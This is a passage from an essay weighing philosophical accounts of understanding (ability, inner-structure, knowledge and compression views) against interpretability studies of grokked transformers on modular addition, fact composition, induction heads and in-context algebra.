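3. Ordinary knowledge of facts also requires abilities to form correct judgments.
4. So the need for abilities doesn't show that understanding is know-how, or that it is anything more than knowledge of facts.

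Sullivan supports step 2 by going through Hills's six abilities. Following an explanation requires the same command of language as learning a fact from someone else. Giving an explanation is answering a "why" question, and people who know a fact can generally answer questions about it. Drawing a conclusion from a reason is a judgment, like the detective's.

Similar cases are harder for Sullivan, and she appeals to the common condition that a person knows something only if they would also have got it right in slightly different circumstances. In her version of the house fire, old 9-volt batteries sparked in a cardboard box. She argues that a homeowner who can explain this can also explain why the fire would still have started if the batteries had been surrounded by newspaper.

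This is the weakest part of the argument, as Morita (2024) illustrates in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause* with an example from chemistry. Alice reads in a textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar, meaning that its electric charge is unevenly spread, because it is shaped like a pyramid. She has good grounds for trusting the book, so she knows the cause. Yet she may be unable to infer that water is polar from learning that its molecule is bent, or to say what would happen if the ammonia molecule were a flat triangle with the nitrogen atom in the middle. (It would not be polar, because the pulls would cancel out.) Alice gained her knowledge through her ability to judge textbooks, but the abilities she lacks concern molecules. Morita concludes that people use abilities they already have to know a cause, whereas understanding means acquiring new ones.

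The condition about slightly different circumstances doesn't close this gap. Alice meets it if she would still have been right about ammonia after picking up another good textbook, even if she has no idea about water. The homeowner is different because Sullivan has already described him as able to work out how the fire started.

Morita concedes that someone who merely knows a cause can answer some what-if questions about it. A child who can't say what would have happened if she hadn't pushed her toy car doesn't know that her push made it move. He says this is because a person must have the concept of a cause before she can know any cause. Only deeper questions, such as the one about flat ammonia, separate understanding from knowledge, and he admits that it is hard to say exactly how deep they must be.

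Sullivan is right that something can require abilities without being know-how. But an ability account doesn't have to call understanding know-how. It needs abilities to be part of understanding, which she grants, and Alice's case suggests that someone can know a cause without having them. Sullivan's potter example is also a useful warning for anyone testing a machine, since a system that gets 60 + 70 right once may be "able" to do so only in the sense that the beginner was able to make a vase.

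### Two scientists and two systems

Chen and colleagues introduce the inner-structure view using a table and a formula for falling objects, called LOOK-UP and EQUATION. The table scores 83 per cent on the test and the formula 76, because the table can record real falls, including the effect of air resistance.

Two imaginary scientists agree on all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark considers test performance at least part of understanding, and so picks LOOK-UP. Dr Decode regards performance as indirect evidence and picks EQUATION for its internal structure. EQUATION contains an explicit formula for how distance depends on time and gravity, a relation that is only implicit in the entries of LOOK-UP's table.

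An ability theorist can disagree with Dr Benchmark, because an ability extends beyond the questions on any one test. Only EQUATION can deal with times missing from the table, so the ability theorist can rank it higher without looking inside either system.

But new questions can't cover every case either, since nobody can test every length of time. Chen and colleagues regard inferring a general ability from observed performance as a major challenge for ability accounts. If EQUATION accurately predicts how objects fall in a vacuum, it might understand falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Further tests can narrow this down, but any claim about an ability covers cases that nobody has tested. Looking at the formula gives a reason to expect particular results in those cases.

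Inner-structure accounts face a similar difficulty. Someone's brain might encode Newton's law of gravitation even though she commonly misapplies it, and most people would hesitate to say she understands it. To count as understanding, an inner structure must therefore affect what its owner does, and it is hard to say how without mentioning abilities.

In practice, researchers often infer inner structure from performance. Chen and colleagues cite a system trained on taxi routes. It predicted routes well, but the implicit street map that researchers reconstructed from sequences of its predictions contained impossible streets. An inner-structure theorist can say that the researchers discovered a bad map, while an ability theorist can say that the system failed a harder test.

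### Block's table machine

LOOK-UP fails on a question about a new length of time only because its table has gaps. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block imagines a table without gaps. He is writing about intelligence rather than understanding, and he argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. He first improves the idea by defining intelligence in conversation as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. Because this definition requires only a capacity, people who are paralysed or prefer to act stupid can still count as intelligent.

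The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. In Block's story, a large team lists every one in which one party's replies are sensible, perhaps by imagining what his Aunt Bertha would say. The judge types a remark. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. When the judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but any wit it shows is the team's, and Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster".

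Block considers the objection that no such machine could exist. Suppose there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them. That makes

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that a definition of intelligence must hold in every conceivable case, so a conceivable counterexample is enough to refute it.

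Another objection is that the machine would fail if the test ran longer than an hour. Block replies that a bigger table could handle any longer time limit, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. A critic might say that people could go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never died, whereas the table must run out. Block accepts this, but points out that the critic is now describing what some inner mechanism would do with more memory, and so is no longer defining intelligence by behaviour alone.

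Rote performance is usually dismissed as too narrow, but this machine's table leaves nothing out within the hour. Delarivière and Van Kerkhove could accept that the machine understands, since they hold that a wide enough range of abilities suffices for understanding, whatever goes on inside. An ability theorist who finds this hard to believe can reply that nobody could build the full table, so anything that converses well on every subject is almost certainly doing more than looking up replies. Block suggests, however, that a smaller table with a few tricks might do as well as most people, who get bored and ramble. Even if he is right that intelligence is more than behaviour, good behaviour can still be strong evidence about what goes on inside.

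Modular addition doesn't offer this protection. The whole table for modulus 113 has only 12,769 entries, which any phone could store. A complete table and a network that has learned to add would give identical answers to every input, and testing them on held-out sums couldn't distinguish them because the table already contains every sum.

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained and the table differ in their histories and procedures. The network had to produce most of the answers without having seen them, whereas someone put every answer into the table. Because input and output alone can't justify treating the two differently, an ability theorist who wants to credit only the network with understanding must consider where the answers came from or divide abilities into parts, as Avigad does when he looks for the steps of a calculation.

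### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld combines inner structure with ability. On his account, one person understands something better than another in a given context to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from an accurate, shorter representation. She needs both the compact representation and a process for unpacking it.

Wilkenfeld knew a student in graduate school who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic so that he could write quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even an easy one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the general strategy and the rules of the system, and works out the rest.

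To measure compression, Wilkenfeld borrows the idea of minimum description length from statistics. The best hypothesis $H$ about some data $D$ is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H),$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of whatever one still has to write down to recover the data with its help. Writing out the modular table answer by answer takes about 87,000 binary digits. A one-sentence rule produces them all and leaves nothing to add.

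Real data also contain random error. Wilkenfeld shows 22 points scattered around a quadratic curve. A curve with many more bends can pass closer to the points, but it follows their random errors along with the pattern and so predicts new points badly. A short description avoids this mistake, known as overfitting, and that is one reason to value understanding. Wilkenfeld accepts an awkward consequence of his account, that if someone wants to understand only those 22 points, the curve with more bends gives her more understanding than the quadratic with a list of its errors.

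Memorised answers don't rule out understanding on this account. Wilkenfeld knows the multiplication table up to 12 by heart, but he could also rebuild it by repeated addition. A network could likewise contain both stored answers and a general procedure. Applying the account to networks takes some care because Wilkenfeld has people in mind and doesn't count compression that only a computer could use. A network's weights may also take up more space than the table they replace, so the procedure they carry out, rather than the weights, would have to be short.

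Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, defends a purer ability view, on which the only measure of understanding is how well someone can use a representation to serve the interests that matter in the context. Accuracy counts because accurate representations tend to be more usable, and an ability theorist can say the same of brevity.

The two views differ on a case where two people can do exactly the same things with equal ease, one from a short rule and the other from a prodigious memory. Wilkenfeld would say the person with the rule understands more, while on Søndergaard's view they would understand equally well. Wilkenfeld argues that the ratio of stored to new information must matter, because it would be odd to treat someone who can derive one new consequence of a theory as the equal of someone who can come up with whole new proofs. But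 the people in this example differ in what they can produce, so it doesn't show that storing less information is better when the results are the same.

Beckmann and Queloz suggest a reason for linking the two. People care about understanding because it makes someone reliably competent, and they need models compact enough to store, demonstrate and pass on. Compression would then be partly a result of how humans learn from one another, which makes it less obvious that a machine must compress to understand.

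### Performance as understanding or as evidence of it

Chen and colleagues argue that people who debate machine understanding often talk past each other because they don't say whether performance is evidence of understanding or what understanding consists in. A flushed face, for example, is evidence of a fever, whereas a high body temperature is what a fever consists in. If performance constitutes understanding, a system with the full range of abilities understands, and nothing found inside it could show otherwise. If performance is only evidence, examining the system's internal workings could show that it doesn't understand, even if it performs well.

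The same performance can also be stronger evidence of understanding in a person than in a machine. A high score on the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise, is good evidence that a person understands the law, because people who score well can usually handle unfamiliar cases too. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model may get the same score without the same ability to generalise, so anyone who treats the score as evidence has to ask what else it indicates in a machine.

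Ability theorists care most about whether a network correctly answers new kinds of questions, including what-if questions and requests for explanations. To them, finding a general procedure inside the network is useful because it helps predict how the network will answer untested questions. Inner-structure theorists think understanding consists in that procedure, and they treat correct answers as a reason to look for it.

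Suppose researchers found that a network passed every test using hundreds of unrelated shortcuts. An inner-structure theorist would withdraw the claim that it understands, while an ability theorist would look for cases where the shortcuts fail and keep the claim if they found none. A knowledge theorist would mainly want to know whether the network represents the reason for its answer, and would give more weight to a correct explanation in words if the same representation also helped produce the answer. If one short procedure served many different tasks, that would count directly in favour of understanding on Wilkenfeld's account, but only indirectly on Søndergaard's, where ten separate but equally usable procedures would be just as good.

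## The case that a grokked circuit understands a principle

Beckmann and Queloz (2025, revised 2026) argue that a network can understand a principle, and their main example is the network that adds modulo 113. They start from an idea many epistemologists share, that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. In their terms, a language model has "conceptual understanding" if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as the many ways of referring to the Golden Gate Bridge. It has "state-of-the-world understanding" if it also connects things that are linked by facts, such as Marie Curie and physics. "Principled understanding", which they rank highest, means grasping a rule that unifies many separate facts.

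Someone with principled understanding no longer depends on remembered cases and is better able to draw correct conclusions about new ones. Beckmann and Queloz hold that a network reaches this stage when it switches from relying on stored input-output pairs to carrying out a compact procedure that produces the right output for a whole class of inputs. An induction head doesn't qualify, because it only repeats what came before and doesn't bring any facts under a principle.

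Their opponents think language models merely continue familiar strings of text, which would make them rough approximations of Block's table machine. If networks could do only that, one trained on part of an addition table should memorise that part and fail on the rest.

### Adding by turning a circle

Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons on about 3,830 sums. It takes two number symbols and an equals sign as input and outputs a score for each of the 113 possible answers.

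The procedure it learned is easiest to picture on a circle with 113 evenly spaced marks, numbered from 0 to 112. Each step between marks is a turn of 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19 degrees. Adding two numbers means starting at 0, turning by the first number of steps, and then turning by the second. Since 113 steps lead back to 0, sums of 113 or more wrap around automatically.

For example, the ordinary sum of 55 and 71 is 126, and 126 − 113 = 13. On the circle, 55 steps make a turn of 175.2 degrees and 71 steps make 226.2 degrees. Together they make 401.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 41.4 degrees and ends at the mark for 13.

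A network has no circle to turn, but it can store a position on one as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. If $w = 2\pi/113$ is the angle of one step (in radians, where $2\pi$ is a full turn), then the number $a$ has the coordinates $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$. The network's first set of weights converts each number symbol into coordinates of this kind. The position after both turns then follows from two identities taught in school trigonometry:

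$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

With $a = 55$ and $b = 71$, they give

$$(-0.997)(-0.692) - (0.083)(-0.722) = 0.750$$

$$(0.083)(-0.692) + (-0.997)(-0.722) = 0.662$$

which are the coordinates of 13. The difficult part for a network is multiplying quantities that both depend on the input, because its basic operation is to add up inputs with fixed weights. Two of the attention heads and most of the neurons carry out these multiplications approximately.

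The network still has to convert the position into an answer. It does so by giving each candidate answer $c$ a score. In terms of the circle, it turns back by $c$ steps and checks how close this comes to the starting point:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The cosine is 1 at the starting point and smaller everywhere else. For $c = 13$, turning back 13 steps from 126 leaves 113, a full turn, so the score is 1. For $c = 70$, turning back 70 steps leaves 56, almost half a turn, so the score is close to −1. Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ don't depend on the numbers being added, the network can store them in its output weights, and this last stage needs only a weighted sum.

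### Why one circle is not enough

On this circle, the right answer, 13, scores 1, and its neighbors, 12 and 14, score 0.998. Training rewards a network for scoring the right answer far above the others, which is hard to do when the lead is only 0.002.

The network increases the right answer's lead by using several circles that turn at different speeds. At frequency $k$, each number counts for $k$ times as many steps, so $w$ becomes $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer still scores 1 at every frequency, because $k$ full turns also end at the starting point. At frequency 14, the neighbouring candidate 12 scores only 0.71. But 5 scores 0.998, because it is 8 away from 13 and 14 × 8 = 112, which is one step short of a full turn.

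Every frequency has this problem, because 113 is prime and so some multiple of $k$ always falls one step short of a full turn. But the near misses fall on different candidates at different frequencies. At frequency 35, candidate 5 scores −0.99. The network therefore adds the scores from all five frequencies, and low scores at some frequencies offset a wrong candidate's high score at another. The table shows the result for 55 + 71 if all the frequencies count equally.

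| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 12 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong candidates are 29 and 110, which tie, so the lead is now about 2.4. The trained network gives some frequencies slightly more weight than others, but Nanda and colleagues found that a sum of five such cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. When they trained four more networks from different random starting weights, each learned the same procedure with its own three or four frequencies.

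### When the procedure took over

To check that the network uses these waves, Nanda and colleagues replaced parts of it with the formulas. When they substituted the sum of five cosines for the network's scores, its error on unseen sums fell to about a fifth of what it had been. Keeping only the ten patterns of neuron activity that carry the sines and cosines for the five frequencies halved the error, while removing only those patterns made the network do worse than if it had given every answer the same score.

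They then applied similar ablations to copies of the network saved during training. One removes the five frequencies from the scores and measures the error on the training sums. This does little harm to memorised answers, which don't depend on a few particular frequencies, but it ruins answers that come from the circles. The reverse ablation keeps only the five frequencies, to measure how well the circles work without memorisation.

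The ablations show when each of the three phases of grokking began. The network memorised the training sums during the first 1,400 passes through them, when it did not need the five frequencies. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, its performance hardly changed, but removing the five frequencies damaged its answers on the training sums more and more, which means it had begun to calculate answers it had already memorised. Accuracy rose sharply during the clean-up, which lasted from pass 9,400 to pass 14,000.

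Weight decay favours the procedure over the memorised answers because storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than storing one procedure that produces them all. The networks didn't grok without weight decay or some similar pressure. According to Barez and colleagues, this account of competition between the two solutions also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising after further training on a much smaller set of examples.

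The middle phase is the best evidence for Beckmann and Queloz's view. The network went from recalling the answers to calculating them while its answers to the training sums stayed the same, so a test on those sums alone would not have shown the change.

### Which conditions the circuit meets

Beckmann and Queloz claim that this simple circuit "functionally satisfies the main conditions for explanatory understanding". They list the following:

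- The circuit embodies a network of explanatory connections.
- These connections are true, since they rest on the trigonometric identities.
- They unify many arithmetical facts under a single principle.
- The circuit compresses a large store of memorised cases, as Wilkenfeld's account requires.
- It has the inferential capacities that philosophers such as Hills associate with grasping, because it generalises correctly to all inputs.
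- It meets several criteria for being justified: it has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and it reflects a pursuit of simplicity through weight decay.

The case is strongest for unification and compression. One procedure replaced thousands of stored answers, and Beckmann and Queloz cite measurements showing that networks typically become less complex as they grok. The procedure is more compact, but the network still has more than 200,000 weights. The case that the network pursues simplicity is weaker, because the researchers chose to apply weight decay and the network would have gone on memorising without it. Similarly, a pupil who gives short proofs only because the teacher deducts marks for long ones isn't obviously pursuing simplicity, although the proofs may be just as good.

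It is harder to say whether the circuit contains an explanation. A teacher would usually explain why 55 + 71 is 13 modulo 113 by adding the numbers to get 126, then subtracting 113. No part of the network computes 126 or subtracts anything. Beckmann and Queloz also note this, adding that the network doesn't need the rule about remainders because sines and cosines repeat after a full turn. But a teacher could equally well explain the sum by turning a wheel with 113 positions, and a pupil who understood the wheel would understand why the answer is 13. The circuit follows this less common but correct explanation.

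In another network, the steps match the textbook rule more directly. In *Do Transformers Learn What Theory Predicts?*, Lu, Schmidt and Zhao trained a transformer to add 1 to a binary number, as in 0111 + 1 = 1000. The rule is to flip a digit if all the digits to its right are 1, because a carry reaches it only then. They wrote this rule as three quantities for each position: the original digit, whether a carry arrives, and the new digit. They searched the network's activations for a part that behaved like each quantity, then swapped that part between two inputs and compared the output with the rule's prediction. The two agreed in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, where chance would give 50. When they searched for quantities from wrong rules, agreement was no better than chance. In this network, the reason for an answer, that a carry arrives, corresponds to something inside the network that helps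 to cause the answer.

Lu and colleagues saw the agreement jump from chance to over 95 per cent just as the network generalised, whereas the waves in the modular addition network grew over thousands of passes. Part of this difference may be due to how each was measured. Each answer in a swap test is either right or wrong, so a procedure could grow for some time before it is strong enough to determine any answers.

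### Held-out sums and Hills's six abilities

Beckmann and Queloz base their case for the inferential condition on the network's success with sums it has never seen. This success bears most directly on the fourth of Hills's six abilities, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Accuracy on the training sums is poor evidence for the third, drawing the conclusion in the original case, because the network could have memorized the answers. The ablations strengthen the case for the third ability by showing that, by the end of training, the network needs the circles even for sums it had previously memorized.

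The match is loose even for these two abilities. Hills has in mind a person who starts from the reason, which here is that the ordinary sum is 126 and the numbers wrap at 113. The network receives only the symbols for 55 and 71. Its intermediate position on the circles could count as the reason from which it gets the answer, but then the network has produced the reason for itself, which isn't quite the ability Hills describes.

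Abilities 5 and 6 run in the opposite direction, from the fact to the reason. The network can't attempt either, because it can't take an answer as input. It can't even fill the gap in 55 + ? = 13, which is much easier than finding a reason. Someone who understands the wheel can start at 13 and go back 55 steps to reach 71. Researchers could get 71 out of the network by trying all 113 symbols in the second place and seeing which one yields 13, but then the researchers would be working backwards, not the network.

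Abilities 1 and 2, following an explanation and giving one, need some form of language, and the network has none. Held-out accuracy therefore supports one of the six abilities, or two when combined with the ablations. The claim that generalisation gives the circuit "the inferential capacities associated with grasping" goes beyond this evidence.

Beckmann and Queloz have a good reply to part of this. Hills wrote her list for people, who talk. Following and giving explanations are ways of sharing an understanding, and it would be odd if having an understanding required being able to share it. Hills herself recognises an implicit kind, and Hersh's mathematicians understand proof without being able to say what it is. On this view, the network lacks only a means of expression. It contains something that an explanation could report, since its states correspond to positions on circles and cause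 its answers, and Nanda and colleagues could describe the procedure in a few lines.

The reply works well for abilities 1 and 2 but less well for 5 and 6, because finding a reason doesn't require speech. A fire investigator can silently work out from the state of a burned house that the wiring was faulty. The network also differs from the person with tape over her mouth, because removing an obstacle wouldn't give it these abilities. Someone would have to add new parts and train them, and the abilities would then belong to the larger system. The defensible claim is that the circuit has one important part of what Hills calls cognitive control, along with a procedure that a larger system might use for the rest.

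Beckmann and Queloz also limit their claim to what they call "crystallised" understanding, because the circuit stays as it is once training ends. "Fluid" understanding would let a model work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. They warn that in a large model such a circuit would work alongside many others, some of them crude, so the model's answers might not depend on it.

### Whether a held-out sum is a new case

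Each number symbol occurs in about 67 of the training sums, so every held-out sum combines two familiar symbols in an unfamiliar pair. This is enough for Hills, who asks only for a similar case, and it also fits Beckmann and Queloz's description of a new instance of the same principle. Too few of the held-out sums are reversals of training sums for reversal alone to explain the network's success.

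Other philosophers' examples require more. In Newman's, philosophy students had to see for themselves that a hang-glider was the same kind of case as a plane. The network never has to recognise a case, because every input it can receive is already formatted as a sum modulo 113. It also never receives an input for which its principle fails, as it would if someone could change the modulus.

The training set and the held-out set together make up the whole table, so researchers know how the network does on every possible input, which is more than anyone knows about a person's grasp of arithmetic. But with no harder sums left to try, this task can't show whether the network would apply its principle to material it had never practised on. Testing that requires a task in which a network has learned certain facts but has never had to use them with the rule.

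### Composition and comparison

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, built two tasks of this kind. The first is composition, or chaining two facts together. If Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, then Barack's wife was born in 1964. The network had to give the final answer without writing down the middle step.

The researchers made up 2,000 entities and 40,000 single facts about them, and set aside 2,000 of the facts. In the main experiment, they trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 single facts and on about 274,000 chains that used only the other 38,000. They then tested it on new chains of those 38,000 facts, which resembled a test on held-out sums. A second test used chains of the set-aside facts, which had appeared in training only as single facts.

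The network grokked the first test. After about 14,000 steps it had learned its training examples almost perfectly but had never got more than 9.2 per cent of the new chains right. After roughly fifty times as much training, it got nearly all of them right. It showed no sign of generalising to the set-apart facts, even when Wang and colleagues continued training to 2 million steps.

They used patching to find out why. The lower layers look up the first fact and find the middle entity, Michelle. The upper layers then look up the second fact, her year of birth. Since a standard transformer has different weights in each layer, a fact used as a second step must be stored again in the upper layers. Training stored a fact there only if some training chain used it as a second step, and no training chain used the set-apart facts. Given a chain of those facts, the network's lower layers still found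 the correct middle entity, but its upper layers did not contain the second fact.

The composition circuit closely fits the description of principled understanding. It lets the network store at most two copies of each of the 40,000 single facts, instead of memorising about 314,000 single facts and chains. The network replaced memorised cases with a compact procedure and passed the usual held-out test. Yet it couldn't apply the procedure to stored facts that it hadn't been trained to combine. We would hesitate to say that a child had grasped how to combine facts if she could do it only with facts she had already practised combining.

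In the second task, the network learned the values of 20 attributes, such as age, for 1,000 entities and had to compare two entities on an attribute, for example by identifying the younger one. The researchers again kept some facts out of every training comparison. The network again generalised only after long training, but it also succeeded with the facts it had never compared. It could do this because the circuit's lower layers look up both values in parallel and its upper layers only compare them, so one copy of each fact is enough.

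Both networks grokked a rule and passed the ordinary held-out test, but one rule generalized much further than the other. An ability theorist would want the second test for this reason. The networks' inner structure explains the result, because someone who knew both circuits could have predicted which network would fail.

In a harder version of the comparison task, Wang and colleagues left some entities' values out of training. For these entities, the training data included only some comparisons with entities whose values were given. The network then compared pairs of the entities with missing values with 99.3 per cent accuracy, and its activations encoded most of those values. This is the closest that any of these networks comes to Hills's fifth ability. Two people's ages explain why one is older than the other, and the network derived such values from the comparisons. But it did so over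 a long course of training, whereas Hills has in mind someone who can find a reason when she hears a fact.

### Does the composition network lack the rule or the facts?

A defender of the composition network could say that it has the rule but can't retrieve some of the facts at the second step, just as a person can know a name and fail to recall it in the middle of an argument. A critic would say that the network never learned the rule in a general form. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 help decide between these two views.

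*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) confirms that the difficulty lies in the second step. It reports that networks in a similar setting first memorise, then generalise to new chains of practised facts, and eventually generalise to some chains that include unpractised ones. For the second step, though, the networks still needed training examples with particular chain structures.

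One remedy is to use the same weights in every layer, so that the upper layers can draw on facts stored in the lower ones. Wang and colleagues found that this helps, and He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied such networks in more detail in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* Their networks learned to chain set-apart facts after about a million steps. The researchers then taught them 2,000 new facts. If a chain needed a new fact in its first step, the networks could often answer straight away. If it needed one in the second step, they found the right middle entity but not the final answer. The missing second copy can't be the whole explanation, because these networks have only one set of weights to store facts in.

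He and colleagues also produced what they call fake grokking. They gave a network extra training chains that used the set-apart facts only in the second step. Its accuracy on unseen chains rose late in training, as in grokking, but the correct middle entity didn't show up in its intermediate layers. The researchers looked for the entity by decoding each layer as though it were the last, and could have missed it if the network stored it in some other form. But this network also failed to chain new facts with old ones, which suggests that it was doing something different. High accuracy on unseen cases, even when it arrives late, does not guarantee that a network has the circuit that produces such accuracy in other networks.

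Training can also produce the right answers by a shortcut. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) proposes training a network to map each middle entity to itself. According to Venuto and Venuto (2026) in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the network can then answer chains without having seen any in training, but it appears to go directly from the first entity to the answer rather than through two steps. The method didn't work when they tried it on their own, more complex task.

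Venuto and Venuto changed only the training examples and kept a standard transformer. They showed the network each individual fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder in front, which put the fact in the position it would have as the second step of a chain. They added no chains of set-apart facts. The network had scored near zero on such chains with the original examples, but with the new ones it eventually got them all right.

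In further runs, the network failed on chains of the set-apart facts when only those facts appeared in the new format, so the practised facts had to share the format. When the researchers removed all chains from training, the network did not learn to chain any facts. It therefore needed to learn the rule from practised facts and to have a link between those facts and the set-apart ones. This favours the defender, since the rule did carry over to facts that the network had never seen in a chain.

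The critic still has a point, because when Venuto and Venuto showed the network only some of the set-apart facts in the new format, it learned to chain only some of them. In a larger version of the task, this partial exposure wasn't enough to make it generalise. A person who knows how to combine facts can usually use a new one at either end of an inference without first rehearsing it in that position.

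## Rules worked out from the prompt

The networks that grokked addition and composition can use only the rules stored in their weights during training. In-context learning allows a harder test because the prompt contains examples of the rule. Researchers can therefore test a network on rules or symbols that were absent from its training.

### How an induction head copies

The simplest circuit of this kind is the induction head, a pair of attention heads that can predict "Jordan" after a second "Michael" when "Michael Jordan" appeared earlier in the prompt. Beckmann and Queloz explain that an attention head computes a query for the current token, which specifies the kind of information to look for, and a key for each earlier token, which labels the information available there. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that token.

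Suppose the prompt is the random string "plum 4 red zinc 4", where each word or digit is one token. The circuit continues it with "red" in three steps:

1. At "red", a head in an early layer copies information from the token just before. The numbers for "red" now include a mark that means "comes after 4". The same head marks every other token with its own predecessor.
2. At the second "4", a head in a later layer computes a query that matches any token with the mark "comes after 4". The key for "red" fits.
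3. The later head copies "red" to the current position and raises its score as the next token.

No weight links "4" to "red", so the circuit does not depend on content, whereas the grokked addition circuit works only with its own number symbols.

Beckmann and Queloz therefore consider the circuit a step towards understanding a principle, though it doesn't embody one because it connects no facts. Arguably, "what came next before will come next again" is a principle too, and it is useful in ordinary text. But an induction head can only output something that the prompt already contains. Given "2 3 5, 4 1 5, 6 2", where the third number in each group is the sum of the other two, it would find the earlier 2 and propose 3, which came after it. The right answer is 8, which isn't in the prompt. Researchers need questions like this one to find out whether a network has worked out a rule.

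### Inferring a formula from examples

He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on many such questions. Each rule has the form

$$z = ax + by \pmod{29},$$

where a and b are whole numbers from 0 to 28, which makes 841 possible rules. A prompt contains up to 32 examples of x, y and z that follow the same rule, but it never gives a or b. If a = 4 and b = 7, the prompt might begin with 1, 2, 18 and 3, 1, 19. The network would then have to complete 5, 5 with 26, because 20 + 35 = 55 and 55 − 29 = 26.

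Tianyu He and colleagues kept some rules and some pairs of x and y out of training, so they could test new rules and new pairs separately. Networks trained on few rules learned, at best, to handle new pairs under familiar rules. The researchers think these networks matched the examples to a rule they had memorised and then applied it. Such a network passes an ordinary held-out test but fails when the rule is new. Six-layer networks solved new rules only if they had trained on about 256 rules or more. As they gained this ability, they got worse on their training examples, which suggests that they had switched to a different method.

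By checking which questions the networks got right, He and colleagues identified two methods. In ratio matching, the network looks for an example whose inputs are a multiple of those in the question. The pair (3, 6) is 3 times (1, 2), so its answer is 3 × 18 = 54, or 25 after wrapping. This doesn't help with (5, 5), which isn't a multiple of either example. In modular regression, the network combines several examples:

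$$(5, 5) = 2 \times (1, 2) + (3, 1), \qquad z = 2 \times 18 + 19 = 55 \equiv 26.$$

Ratio matching with one example covers only 29 of the 841 possible pairs, while combining two examples that aren't multiples of each other is enough to cover all of them. Four-layer networks relied on ratio matching when the prompt had very few examples. With about ten, they had switched to combining examples and solved new rules almost perfectly. Two-layer networks had learned to multiply an example but had barely learned to add examples together, so they kept using ratio matching and did worse.

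Activations in the networks that could solve new rules fit this account. One attention head laid out pairs of numbers on a circle made of smaller circles, an arrangement that turns multiplication into rotation. The pattern deteriorated in networks that had trained on fewer rules.

Neither method requires the network to find a and b. Someone could answer every question about a rule by scaling the examples and adding them together, without being able to say that the rule was "4 times the first number plus 7 times the second".

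The ability also depended on how the networks were trained. In six-layer networks trained on 256 rules, it appeared and then faded with further training, apparently because the networks came to rely on memorisation instead, so the researchers had to stop training early. They also had to choose the training rules in a regular pattern and include every rule equally often in each batch of examples. With randomly composed batches, the networks didn't learn any of the rules.

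Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, trained six-layer networks on the same kind of task and also needed 256 to 512 training rules before the networks answered correctly on new rules. Accuracy on the hardest test, with both new rules and new pairs, was sensitive to how much of the data they used for training. When they replaced some of the answers in the prompt's examples with random numbers, accuracy fell smoothly as the proportion of wrong examples grew, which is good evidence that the networks were using the examples.

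Qchohi and Rossi also found a sign of grokking that researchers can measure without knowing the right answers. They sampled slightly different versions of a network's weights, all plausible given the training data, and measured how much their predictions disagreed:

$$\text{disagreement} = H(\text{average prediction}) - \text{average } H(\text{single prediction}).$$

Here H is the entropy, which is high when a prediction spreads probability over many answers. Disagreement dropped sharply when the networks began to generalise. But low disagreement can't replace a test, since all the versions could give the same wrong answer.

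### Symbols that change their meaning

In these tasks, the symbol for 18 always stands for 18, so a network can learn during training how 18 relates to every other number. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) removed these fixed meanings in *In-Context Algebra*. They gave their network facts about groups, such as addition on a clock with four positions, but assigned letters to the elements at random in each prompt. The letter k might stand for zero in one prompt and for a reflection of a square in the next.

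A prompt for the four-position clock could use k for 0, r for 1, d for 2 and m for 3. It would then contain facts such as rr = d, because 1 + 1 = 2. The network had to work out how the letters combine from the facts alone. It had four layers and trained on prompts of 200 facts, which came from clocks with three to ten positions and from the symmetries of the triangle, the square and the pentagon. A prompt could mix facts from several of these groups.

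For the main test, Todd and colleagues removed every fact that the network could copy, so if the question was "rm =", neither rm nor mr appeared earlier in the prompt. The network still got more than 99 per cent right. It did almost as well on the three groups of eight elements that they had left out of training, where both the meanings of the letters and the underlying structure were new.

The network used copying when possible and two other methods otherwise. Those two methods are easy to follow with the facts rr = d, rd = m and rk = r.

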